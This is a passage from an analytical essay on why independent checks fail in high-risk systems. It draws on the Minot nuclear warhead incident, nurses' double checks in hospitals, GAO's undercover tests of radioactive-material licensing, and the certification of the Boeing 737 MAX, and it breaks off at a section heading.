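Raaberg blamed poor training, discipline, supervision and leadership. He traced the mistake to the scheduling meetings but called the handling team's failures the root cause. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that about 10 people had broken five procedures and that another 10 to 15 had contributed to the scheduling errors. In their prepared statement, he and two other generals described a breakdown among a small group of airmen at the two bases.

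The Defense Science Board gave more weight to changes that had built up over more than a decade. To save time, crews had begun hitching the trailer before the shelter check was finished. Placards and orange cones had once marked harmless missiles, but at Minot a sheet of paper had replaced them. The Air Force had also stopped having crews physically check serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at every handover. It kept this practice for the warheads of long-range missiles. The reason given was that those warheads, unlike bomber weapons, regularly left the base.

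The longer history explains more of the evidence. Members of the Defense Science Board's task force talked to other crews and found that some did not think the word "verify" on their checklist required them to look. Raaberg's own findings about untrained controllers and spot checks also suggest that the problem went beyond a few careless people. Several crews at two bases are unlikely to have all happened to be careless on the same two days.

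A shared belief is a better explanation. The crews who moved the missiles and flew them south apparently thought the load was harmless, so they saw little reason to check it. Suppose each of four crews skips its check on one move in five. If they skip independently, all four skip on only one move in 625. But if they skip on the same moves because they all believe the load is harmless, one move in five goes unchecked. This is a common-cause failure, and it is especially bad here because the checks were meant to catch mistaken beliefs about the load.

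The Minot wing had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996 and failed one, and Raaberg found no trend in the reports that pointed to the incident. But in June 2007 a two-person handling crew failed an unannounced test of how it entered a shelter and checked missiles. A sergeant from that crew did the same job on the day G2203 left its shelter. Raaberg also observed that units tended to show inspectors a well-trained team and keep the others out of sight. An announced inspection measures how well people check when they know they are being watched, which is little evidence of how well they check on an ordinary day.

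The Air Force removed seven leaders, including a wing commander, and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. Three reviews produced 132 recommendations. The Air Force counted every nuclear weapon in its custody and halted normal work at its nuclear units for extra training. It also added handling rules to close the gaps that had let the warheads out. According to the Black Vault, an archive of government documents, the Air Force's civilian and military heads resigned in June 2008 in connection with this and other incidents, and the service later put all its nuclear bombers and missiles under one new command.

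It was not clear that more inspections would help. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that a new review by the board, three and a half years after the flight, found progress but recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units.

### Two people, and then more guards

The handling team at Minot worked under the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Two people enter the shelter together first, and a third controls who else may come in. The rule lets each person see and stop a forbidden act by the other. It is much less effective against an honest mistake that both share, because they arrive together with the same instructions and expectations.

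*Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), a consultants' paper on checking in dangerous industries, distinguishes peer checks from independent verification. In a peer check, or two-person check, colleagues stand side by side and agree on an action before one of them takes it. In independent verification, someone who was not there at the time later establishes the state of the equipment for themselves. Only independent verification gives much reason to expect the two people's errors to be separate.

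The political scientist Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding people can even make things worse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan described three ways this could reduce security.

One is that an extra component can introduce a fault that takes down the whole system. In his example, a second aircraft engine helps if the first one stops, but each engine might also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Suppose an engine stops on one flight in 1,000 and starts a fatal fire on two flights in a million, and the aircraft can fly on any one engine. With a single engine, about 1,002 flights in a million end in disaster. Two engines reduce this to five, but three raise it to six and four to eight. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because any new recruit might be an insider working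 for the attackers.

This danger is smaller at a gate where every checker must approve, because a corrupt checker, unlike a corrupt guard with a key, cannot let an attacker in without the others.

The next danger, shirking, applies to both guards and checkers. People do less when they think others will do the job, which psychologists call the bystander effect. They also take their cue from one another, so a worrying sign looks harmless when nobody else seems worried. If the testimony is accurate, the exchange in the Minot shelter fits this well, because a man who saw no sign of a check accepted a colleague's word that the pylon was ready.

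Sagan's remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because the system feels safe. The decision to stop signing for bomber weapons may be an example. The weapons stayed on a guarded base, which apparently made another safeguard seem unnecessary.

Other researchers thought Sagan's argument was too gloomy or focused on the wrong issue. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires* (2007), summarises their replies. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, focused on each guard's effectiveness and discussed why it might rise as well as fall as the force grows. Yellman argued that Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as spare components, because one guard may not be able to do the whole job. Carroll considered the feeling of safety the most important effect.

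Bunn's emphasis on individual effectiveness makes the dispute easier to settle in principle. If a force's strength is the number of guards multiplied by the effectiveness of each, doubling the guards weakens it only if each becomes less than half as effective. A larger force can therefore be stronger even if its guards shirk somewhat. It would be worse than a smaller one only if they shirked a great deal or included a few insiders.

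Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's mechanisms in a computer simulation. In the basic model, managers who think security is too low hire guards until it reaches the level they want. He then added insiders, whose number depends on the size of the force and the chance that any one guard is an infiltrator. That chance rises as the force outgrows the managers' ability to supervise it. With insiders in the model, security improved at first but fell before reaching the target. The managers kept hiring guards, which brought in more insiders, until the budget ran out.

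Shirking made hiring less efficient and worsened the damage from insiders. Overcompensation did not cause a reversal, though it left the system more vulnerable to insiders. The simulation therefore supported two of the three mechanisms. It tests whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent and can't show how often real guards behave this way. The reversal also depends on the assumption that supervisory capacity stays fixed however many people managers hire. An organisation that recruited supervisors along with guards might avoid the reversal.

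### Double checks in hospitals

Evidence about real checkers is easier to find in hospitals, where two nurses often check a dose before a patient receives it. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019), a newsletter column, cites a Canadian calculation that an independent double check would reduce an error rate of 5% to one in 400. That figure is 5% of 5%, which assumes the errors are independent.

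The same column puts the error reduction reported in the medical literature at about 30%. That would lower the error rate from 5% to 3.5%, which is 14 times the rate in the Canadian calculation. In the formula for the joint miss rate, two people who each err 5% of the time would reach 3.5% if φ were about 0.68. This value is only a rough guide, since some of the shortfall must come from checks that nurses skipped or hurried.

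Even the 30% is uncertain. Koyama and colleagues reviewed the research in 2019 and found 13 studies, of which only three were randomised trials, one of them in a simulated setting. Patient Safety Solutions reports that three of the 13 were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double checking, one found no association, and the third measured only whether staff followed the procedure. None of the 13 examined whether double checking reduced harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say that two checkers were better than one.

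Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, watched nurses give medicines to children in hospital. Independent double checks were very rare because the first nurse usually shared information that could influence the second. Where the hospital required a double check, the researchers found no clear link between double checking and fewer errors. Where it was optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors, though nurses who ask for a second look may also be more careful in other ways. The findings count against double checking as nurses usually practise it, but they provide little evidence about how well independent checks would work, because the researchers saw so few.

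Patient Safety Solutions lists several reasons why a second check fails. A junior nurse may not want to contradict a senior one, or may assume that somebody quick at arithmetic got the sum right. Each nurse may count on the other to catch a mistake. Sometimes one reads the items aloud while the other just nods. Interruptions and lack of time make this worse, and people tend to stop looking once the first few details seem correct.

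Watson and Sides found much the same at a British nuclear operator, where a large proportion of human failures involved checking. Two-person checks had become a superficial routine, which had lowered the operators' opinion of safety checks in general, including the independent ones. If that is typical, a weak check wastes time and also leads people to take other checks less seriously.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety body, still recommends independent double checks for selected tasks, but not for every high-risk medicine, partly because of the time involved. Its 2019 advice, which Patient Safety Solutions summarises, gives examples such as insulin, heparin and intravenous chemotherapy, where a mistake can do great harm. Hospitals should first decide which error they want to catch and whether something else would catch it better. A barcode scanner may be more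 reliable for confirming the patient, medicine and dose, while a second nurse may be better at noticing a wrongly programmed pump or a tube connected to the wrong line.

### Designing a second human check

The best-supported change is to hide the first checker's answer from the second until both have finished. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices includes this in its definition of an independent double check. Watson and Sides explain that a second checker who already knows the first result expects to see it again, and so can miss an error.

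Hiding verdicts would not have been enough at Minot, though, because the crews got their false expectation from the schedule. They needed a question they could not answer from it. Somebody who has seen the whiteboard is likely to say yes to "Is this the ferry load?", but answering "What does the label in each window say?" requires looking with a flashlight. A hospital simulation by White and colleagues, described by Patient Safety Solutions, supports this kind of wording. Nurses caught more errors of some types when their checklist named the exact details to compare on the label and the order. A general reminder to think critically made almost no difference.

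It also helps if the second checker uses different evidence from the first. The head of the maintenance bay knew that G2203 was not ready because she knew what had passed through her shop. She was the most independent source of information that morning, but the procedure did not require anyone to consult her. Raaberg recommended testing every missile that leaves the storage area with a Geiger counter or similar detector. A detector's reading does not depend on the schedule, the paper signs or the crew's opinion of the load, so it could catch a mistake shared by everyone involved.

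Someone also has to be accountable for the result. The Defense Science Board found confusion about who was responsible for weapons outside the storage area. It wanted the wing commander to approve every movement of weapons outside that area, and crews to sign for the weapons again at each handover. Raaberg also wanted commanders to take formal custody of their weapons, which until then had been the job of a junior accounting officer.

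The case for naming one person rests on investigators' judgement, and nobody appears to have tested it as White and colleagues tested checklists. Minot is a reason not to expect too much from it, because the handling team already included a man responsible for making sure the shelter checks took place, and the checks still did not happen. A signature beside a serial number is somewhat harder to give without looking, because the signer has to find the number first. The signer should read it from the missile, but a crew in a hurry could copy it from the paperwork.

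## Licences for radioactive material, tested by undercover investigators

American regulators of radioactive material once licensed many new buyers after checking their applications only against other paperwork. They now send an official to meet unknown applicants at their premises before granting a licence, which makes this a witnessed check. Undercover investigators have tested the system by posing as companies that did not exist.

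Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, and industrial firms use them to find flaws in welds. The main security worry is a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. In many scenarios it would kill or injure few people but could keep residents and businesses away for a long time, according to *Nuclear Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO audits federal agencies for Congress and ran the undercover tests.

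### From application to delivery

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shares the licensing of radioactive material with state governments. By 2016 it had handed most of this work to 37 "agreement states", whose programmes must be compatible with its own. The NRC itself handled about 2,900 of the country's roughly 21,000 specific licences, the kind a buyer has to apply for.

An applicant's duties depend on how much material it wants. The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts quantities into five categories. Category 3 starts at the smallest amount that could permanently injure someone, category 2 at ten times that amount and category 1 at a thousand times. Amounts in categories 4 and 5 are unlikely to cause permanent injury.

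The applicant first sends a form, and an examiner at the NRC or the state reviews it and asks about any gaps. If no regulator knows the applicant, an official then visits the premises, uses a 14-point checklist and asks about the business, the building, the staff and radiation safety. Applicants for category 1 or 2 material must also show on site that they are ready to apply extra security measures. Once a licensee has the material, an inspector visits within 12 months of the licence date.

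The seller makes the last check. For categories 1 and 2, the seller must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator, either directly or through an online system that also accounts for what the buyer already holds. For smaller quantities, sellers may choose among several methods, some of which do not involve the regulator. A national database tracks each category 1 and 2 source from manufacture to disposal, but not category 3 sources.

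### The three tests

GAO investigators tested different parts of this chain in 2007, 2016 and 2022. *Nuclear Security*, Senate testimony by Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), describes the first test, and GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes the latest.

| Test | Attempts | Successes | Time taken | What stopped the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 licence applications | 1 | 4 weeks | A state examiner announced a visit |
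| 2016 | 3 licence applications | 1 | Not reported | Officials' questions and demands around the visit |
| 2022, US sellers | 2 purchases with forged licences | 2 | Not reported | Nothing |
| 2022, foreign seller | 1 planned purchase with a forged licence | 0 | Not reported | The seller asked the state regulator |

In 2007 the successful application went to the NRC. An examiner phoned after nine days to ask for corrections, and the NRC approved the application four days after the last correction, without a visit. NRC guidance listed 12 checks for examiners to consider, including an internet search and a call to a state office. Examiners who saw no reason for suspicion could skip these checks, even though they were the ones most likely to raise it.

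The other application went to an agreement state that had long visited every new applicant. The investigators had no premises to show, so they withdrew the application when the examiner said she would visit. They then used the NRC licence, which they had altered, to obtain offers from two suppliers for far more material than the NRC had approved, but did not buy any.

On 1 June 2007, GAO told the NRC about its undercover investigation. The NRC suspended specific licensing while it worked out what to change, and issued interim guidance on 12 June. In fuller guidance in September 2008, it told its offices to visit all unknown applicants and to stop presuming that applicants were honest. The agreement states had to do the same from March 2009.

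In the 2016 test of those reforms, investigators rented empty premises for three fictitious companies and deliberately did nothing to make the premises look like working businesses. Officials visited all three. In one case, they asked detailed questions that the investigators struggled to answer, requested business documents that did not exist and could not confirm a claim about a member of staff. In another, they refused to issue a licence until the company had developed the site and installed safe storage.

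The third official accepted written and spoken promises about what the company would build and whom it would hire, and handed over the licence at the end of the visit. This office's application was longer and more detailed than the other two. The investigators altered the licence again and got sellers to commit to supplying a category 2 total, to which the stricter rules should have applied.

After learning of the result, the NRC wrote to all 37 agreement states about the importance of these checks, ran extra training and set up two working groups. It also asked offices to assess how they carried out their visits.

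In 2022 the investigators forged licences instead of applying for them, so the test provides no evidence about visits. Two American sellers each shipped them a category 3 quantity. The investigators refused delivery, and the material never left the control of the seller or shipper. A foreign seller contacted the state regulator, although no US rule required it to and it stood to lose a sale. The state recognised the forgery and alerted the FBI.

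### What the visits contributed

Across the first two tests, the one application that faced no visit succeeded, as did one of the four that faced an actual or promised visit. These numbers alone are weak evidence that visits work, because even if visits had no effect, there would be a 40% chance that the application with no visit was one of the two granted.

In 2007 the company had no premises, so the attempt ended when officials announced a visit. In 2016 all three addresses were real, and the outcome depended on what the official did during the visit. Two offices wanted evidence, while the third accepted promises. A visit therefore gave officials a good opportunity to catch the deception, but not every office used it. One office also followed up a claim after the visit, which gave it evidence from outside the applicant's control.

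A visit can show what is at an address that day, but not what the applicant intends or will do after the official leaves. The NRC says it aims only to find a basis for confidence that the applicant will use the material as described. Its checklist does not require everything to be in place beforehand, which makes sense because few businesses would finish a facility before knowing whether they could use it. But the official then has to judge some promises, and can easily slip back into presuming good faith.

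Visits also don't protect against forged licences, because a forger doesn't need to apply for one. Only the seller can stop a purchase made with a forged licence. Over the three tests, American sellers accepted all five of the altered or forged licences they received. A seller who looks only at the buyer's document will miss a good forgery, however carefully they read it. The foreign seller asked the regulator, whose records did not come from the buyer.

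### What one success in three trials proves

The 2016 result suggests a miss rate of one in three, but the true rate could be very different. Write *m* for the chance that the gate licenses a company like GAO's. The usual exact method gives a 95% interval by finding two values of *m*, one so low that a result of one or more successes would be surprising, and one so high that a result of one or none would be. Each has a 2.5% chance of producing such a result:

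1 − (1 − *m*)³ = 0.025 at the lower end

(1 − *m*)³ + 3*m*(1 − *m*)² = 0.025 at the upper end

The solutions are 0.8% and 90.6%, so the test is compatible with both a gate that almost never fails and one that nearly always does. Estimating a rate of about one in three to within ten percentage points would take roughly 85 trials.

Even that interval assumes that the three applications were a random sample with the same chance of success, which they were not. GAO chose states that issued many licences of the relevant kind, including one with a history of weak regulation, and it acknowledged that the results do not generalise. It also designed the fictitious companies to be easy to catch, so the checks might do worse against someone who made more effort.

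The evidence about sellers is stronger because they accepted a false licence in all five attempts, which gives an interval of 48% to 100% for the acceptance rate. The investigators did not choose sellers at random either, and the earlier sellers only promised to sell, but these results make it hard to argue that sellers usually notice a false licence.

The investigators' single success in 2016 shows that the gate does not stop every fictitious company. Three refusals would have proved very little, because a gate that let through 30% of such companies would still stop three in a row about a third of the time.

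### Why the audits missed it

The NRC also audits its own regional offices and the agreement states, usually every four years. Its reviewers examine licensing and inspections, among other things, and rate each programme. The office that licensed GAO's fictitious company in 2016 had satisfactory ratings in every area, as did one of the two offices that refused. The other office that refused had only recently come off heightened oversight, which was imposed partly because of problems with the qualifications and turnover of its licensing staff.

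The case shows that an office can earn perfect ratings and still license a company that does not exist, though three offices are too few to show that the ratings are worthless. Audits mainly check whether staff followed the required steps. An official who visits, fills in the checklist and believes everything the applicant says may leave much the same file as one who asks hard questions.

Audits catch problems that a few covert tests could easily miss. Between 2009 and 2013, reviewers found that three agreement states were not applying the 2008 guidance consistently. An auditor can read many files and identify the step that went wrong. A covert test can show whether the steps work together against somebody who is lying, but it covers only the steps that the investigators go through. The 2016 test ran from the application to the seller, while the 2022 test covered only the seller.

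Neither method measured the burden of the checks on honest applicants. Covert testers submit only applications that should be refused, so their tests cannot detect wrongful refusals. The tests also reveal little about delay, because the only duration GAO reported was the four weeks in 2007, for an application without a visit.

### The dispute over sellers' checks

GAO recommended in 2016 that sellers of category 3 quantities should have to confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator. The NRC's commissioners ordered work on such a rule in December 2021, and a year later Dorman sent them the staff's draft in *Proposed Rule* (2022). The draft would also have required applicants to show, for example by installing equipment or setting up a facility, that they would use the material as stated. Dorman estimated the net cost at about $23.1 million and recommended the rule without quantifying its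 benefit.

NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) shows that the commissioners split two to two. Two approved the whole draft, including Crowell, who thought it dealt properly with the weaknesses GAO had found (*Rulemaking Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*). The other two accepted only minor changes to the verification methods.

*Comments of Commissioner Caputo on SECY-22-0112* argued that GAO had found isolated failures to apply the rules but no fault in the rules. Caputo objected to imposing costs on more than 4,000 licensees for no quantified benefit, and considered the existing checks on applicants sufficient. She also cited a 2017 staff assessment that the evidence did not support more controls on category 3 sources. Wright (2024), in *Rulemaking Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, also saw no evidence of a threat, vulnerability or consequence that would justify the burden.

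Caputo's first argument is reasonable for the visits. The official who believed GAO's promises in 2016 was not following the guidance, and one failure in three trials cannot show whether such failures are rare. The argument is much weaker for the sellers, because the rules allowed them to rely on methods that did not involve the regulator. Better compliance would not necessarily have stopped the 2022 purchases.

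Caputo also noted that licensees had reported only one event involving a category 3 source between January 2017 and February 2024. This is some evidence that the danger is small, but a fraudulent purchase that nobody noticed would not be in the records. GAO had no example of a criminal buying material with a forged licence. It described a technician whom police arrested in 2019 after he stole three radioactive devices from his workplace, but checking buyers' licences would not have prevented that theft.

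The NRC and GAO disagree mainly about which harms should count. NRC officials told GAO that a dirty bomb made with category 3 material would not do enough damage to justify an immediate order to sellers. The NRC considers prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which are unlikely even with much larger quantities. GAO also counts the deaths that an evacuation could cause, which it expects to number in the hundreds, and economic losses in the billions of dollars. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity and cost $156 million.

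Whether the rule is worth its cost depends largely on which harms count. If an attack would do $1 billion of damage, the rule would pay for itself by lowering the chance of one attack by 2.3 percentage points over the period its costs cover. If the damage would be $156 million, the rule would have to lower that chance by about 15 points. If only immediate radiation injuries count, almost no reduction would be large enough. GAO has the better case, because contamination and evacuation are the main reasons to fear a dirty bomb. But nobody in the dispute estimated how much the rule would reduce the chance of an attack, so its supporters have not shown that it would pay for itself.

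### Where the rule stands in 2026

The tie left the existing rules in place. The commissioners had also split evenly in 2009, over whether to add category 3 sources to the national database. In April 2024 the NRC formally ended work on the verification rule because the commissioners had been "unable to reach a decision" (Federal Register, 2024). Even if they had approved the rule, agreement states, which issue most licences, would have had three years to adopt it.

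In another report, *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), GAO found that the NRC had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations it had received from GAO since 2012. The NRC confirmed that it had stopped nearly all work on them after the vote.

As of March 2026, GAO's online record of its recommendations listed no further action on the verification rule. The NRC was still working to make licences harder to forge, but had postponed part of that work so it could modernise its online verification system. It expected to finish in early 2027. GAO had warned in 2022 that another weakness, which it described only in a restricted report, could make mandatory verification less effective.

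## The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner has more than a million parts and takes years to certify, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer. In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would notice and correct this within about four seconds. The assumption passed several layers of review without being properly tested. The crews of two flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and 346 people died in the crashes.

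### Four layers of checking

The manufacturer makes the first check. Its engineers work out how each function could fail and rate the consequences. The worse the rating, the rarer the failure has to be. A "hazardous" failure may occur no more than once in 10 million flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one no more than once in a billion.

Boeing employees then review much of the evidence and sign as the FAA's representatives, which makes this a delegated check. A dedicated FAA office oversees them and keeps some decisions for itself. Other FAA groups assess how the aircraft will work in airline service and what training its pilots need.

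Finally, foreign authorities validate the American certificate. Under mutual recognition, they accept most of the FAA's findings and examine selected items themselves.

The MAX was the fourth generation of a design from 1967, so it also benefited from a rule for modified aircraft. Boeing had to show only that the changes, and the parts they affected, met the applicable standards. The sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air were the same as on the previous 737, and no change affected them, so they were not reassessed even though a new function depended on them.

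After the crashes, the FAA invited specialists from NASA and nine foreign authorities to review how it had certified the MAX's flight controls, alongside FAA staff who had not worked on the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for modified aircraft, but that the rule did not adequately address how changes interact.

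### One sensor and four seconds

The new function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down when the wing's angle became too steep. Boeing first needed it for tight turns at high speed, where the MAX might otherwise have failed to meet the FAA's handling rules. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military version of the 767 already had a form of it.

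Every MAX had two angle sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In a fact sheet on its proposed reforms, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) said this went against both long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight.

The pilot was supposed to protect against that. Boeing allowed one second to recognise the fault and three more to react. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees a second, so it would travel just over one degree in those four seconds, a movement the pilot should have been able to overcome. A pilot who took eight seconds would have to overcome twice as much movement.

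Those times came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and deliberately wait three seconds before correcting it. The three-second figure dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The joint review found no study to support it. NASA researchers had measured much longer times among airline pilots, even for events the pilots expected. But manufacturers had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

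Boeing also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the pilot would restore the stabiliser's setting after each. It rated a false activation as hazardous, one level below catastrophic.

In its assessment, Boeing multiplied the probability of such a failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. MCAS itself could then fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit of once in 10 million. The review team said this was not a standard approach, and that the one-in-1,000 figure was intended for choosing flight tests. The calculation makes sense only if the failure is much less dangerous elsewhere in the range, but both accidents happened within minutes of an ordinary take-off.

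A separate analysis of combined failures also missed the problem. For the angle sensors, Boeing had examined only what it considered the worst case, with one sensor lost and the other giving false readings, and not the more likely case of a single false reading. Because it already rated the worst case as catastrophic, it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS.

### The late change and the missing pages

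Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds after finding in flight tests that the MAX behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall, when the wing's angle is so steep that it loses lift. Revision D of the software requirements included this change, but Boeing had last updated its safety assessment for Revision C, which covered only high speeds. Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case, so it saw no need to reassess. The FAA certified Revision E, but the review team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C.

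In early 2016, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft pilot manual. No formal process required specialists in operations or human factors to agree to the removal. As a result, the FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of MCAS and could not properly judge what training pilots needed for it.

The FAA rightly asked whether the many differences between the MAX and the previous 737 might together require more training than each would separately. Boeing replied that it had not considered differences in combination on earlier projects and that FAA guidance did not require it to. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016.

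Boeing expected MAX pilots to have experience on the previous 737. But Air Canada bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed had gone straight to the MAX.

### Where the assumption went untested

The table follows the assumption about pilots through the layers, using the joint review's findings.

| Layer | What the checkers had | What happened to the assumption |
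|---|---|---|
| FAA guidance | Reaction times for test pilots | The review team found no study behind them |
| Boeing's safety assessment | The guidance and analyses of earlier 737s | Boeing reused it without formal validation |
| Boeing staff acting for the FAA | MCAS safety documents that the FAA had first kept for itself | They inherited it; the review team describes no fresh test |
| FAA engineers | A late summary of the hazard analysis | They could not assess it independently |
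| FAA training board | Limited information and a manual without MCAS | It did not know enough to question it |
| Foreign authorities | The American findings and their own reviews of Boeing's development process | Europe recommended handing over the combined-failure analysis, which left out a single false reading |

FAA staff knew that MCAS existed, but the details were scattered over many documents and reached groups that had little contact with one another. The hazard analysis arrived too late to influence the design, and its main assumptions remained in Boeing's internal papers. This was worse than at Minot because FAA engineers would first have had to learn that there was something to inspect. The crews at Minot could have shone a flashlight through the window, but they trusted the schedule instead.

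The review team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. If technical staff had understood MCAS, they would likely have demanded a formal analysis. That analysis would likely have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots control with the column. The team knew from two crashes where to look, so its judgement may overstate what a busy engineer would have found in 2015. But it's hard to see how anyone could have found the problem from the papers that the FAA received.

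For this fault, φ in the earlier arithmetic was close to 1. Several organisations took part, but the later ones relied on the assumption without collecting evidence on whether it was true.

### The pilot as the backup

Downer (2009) described the underlying difficulty in *When Failure is an Option*, years before the MAX flew. Claims that an aircraft system fails only once in a billion hours depend on redundancy (a backup for each critical part) and on multiplying the parts' failure rates as if the parts failed independently.

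Tests cannot fully confirm that the two parts are independent, so Downer argues that claims of independence rest on judgement. Engineers can make the parts different, but somebody has to decide which differences matter. A storm or a damp compartment may still affect both parts, even if they respond to different physical quantities.

His examples include a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982. Engineers had considered this so unlikely that pilots learned to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines were thought to be independent, but nobody had considered that flying through volcanic ash could stop all four.

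Downer also points out that people often serve as the backup. On the MAX, the software did not check its sensor against a second one, so the safety case depended on the pilot. But a false reading that set off MCAS also triggered other warnings, which could distract the crew from the moving stabiliser and so make them a less reliable backup. Boeing's analysis of false activation did not adequately allow for this.

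The preliminary accident reports fit this explanation. According to the joint review, both crews faced a more complex situation than the certification process seems to have anticipated, and neither took the immediate action that Boeing expected. Both aircraft ended up with the stabiliser far out of position. The safety issues that the FAA (2022) listed in its account of the MAX's return to service included the single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser.

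A better estimate of pilots' reaction times would have helped, but it would still have been an estimate for a particular set of distractions. Comparing two sensors makes the design less dependent on that estimate. However, two sensors can freeze or be damaged together, and an engineer must still judge how likely that is.

### The case for delegation

The FAA office overseeing Boeing was too small to do the work itself. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in the organisation that acted for the FAA, while the FAA office had 45. Only 24 of those 45 were engineers, some possibly new to the job, and they covered five aircraft programmes. Even with ten times the staff, the office would have had fewer than a third as many people as the Boeing organisation.

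The other reason to delegate is that the people who know an aircraft best usually work for the company that designed it. Most aviation authorities use such people. The joint review held that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety, provided the regulator stays properly involved.

Supporters can also point to the safety record. Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint review, wrote in 2019 that the world had averaged one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. U.S. airlines had had one passenger death in more than a decade. This is good evidence that the whole system worked, including its pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. It is weaker evidence about certification, because the record is measured in flights, and airlines fly a small number of designs millions of times. The FAA could occasionally certify a dangerous design and the record could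 still look excellent for years.

Delegation also went wrong in the MAX's certification. The FAA initially let Boeing's representatives approve about 40% of the project's certification plans, and later let them approve more. The review team saw signs of undue pressure on these employees, and the FAA's own interviews had already led to a finding about such pressure. An employee with a difficult question had to try to settle it inside Boeing before going to the FAA's experts.

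The Democratic majority staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee were harsher after an 18-month investigation. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the five main factors in their report, along with production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and Boeing's influence over its regulator. The majority found failures in Boeing's design and the FAA's oversight, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*.

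The two inquiries differ mostly in emphasis. The House staff accused Boeing of hiding information, whereas the joint review described information that was fragmented, late or missing. Either way, the FAA could not sensibly choose which decisions to keep without knowing what was new and dangerous in the design. A well-chosen 10% of the plans might be enough, but even 60% would be little use if MCAS was in the other 40%.

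### Two crashes and a long wait

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Nine days later, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual telling crews what to do if the stabiliser ran out of control, but the MAX kept flying. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later and lifted the order in November 2020, after about 20 months. Boeing lost billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

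Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. Before the FAA may delegate findings on critical design features, it must review and validate the assumptions about how people will behave. This addresses what went wrong with MCAS, because someone outside the company must now examine those assumptions before others can rely on them.

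The two remaining versions of the MAX then waited a long time for certification. The FAA certified the smallest, the MAX 7, in August 2026 (Werner, 2026, *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification After A Decade*). It certified the largest, the MAX 10, on 20 October, more than five years after that version's first flight. The original MAX took less than five years from application to approval.

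The MAX 10 is the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. Boeing counted more than 2,000 flight hours, 1,000 hours of ground tests and tens of thousands of pages of documents. These figures measure the work involved, but they are poor evidence that the process would catch another flaw like the one in MCAS. The original certification also produced a great deal of paperwork, which is partly why nobody at the FAA saw the whole function.

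The new law caused only part of the delay. Boeing had to redesign an engine anti-icing system that could overheat, and the FAA had to assess a navigation software fault before it could certify the MAX 10. Work on a better angle-sensing system also added to the delay. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, by October 2029 existing MAX aircraft must have protection against false angle readings and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings.

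Boeing had 1,555 orders for the MAX 10 when the FAA approved it, so the wait was expensive for the company and its customers. Airlines could fly other aircraft in the meantime, though often with higher fuel bills. These losses are real but easier to recover from than a crash. If the additional checks prevented even one accident like those of 2018 and 2019, they could justify a long delay. Nobody can tell whether they did, because accidents that were prevented can't be counted.

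The law has not ended delegation. Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* reports that Boeing recently regained the power to certify individual aircraft. This means certifying that each finished aircraft is safe to fly, which is separate from approving the design.

### Foreign regulators look for themselves

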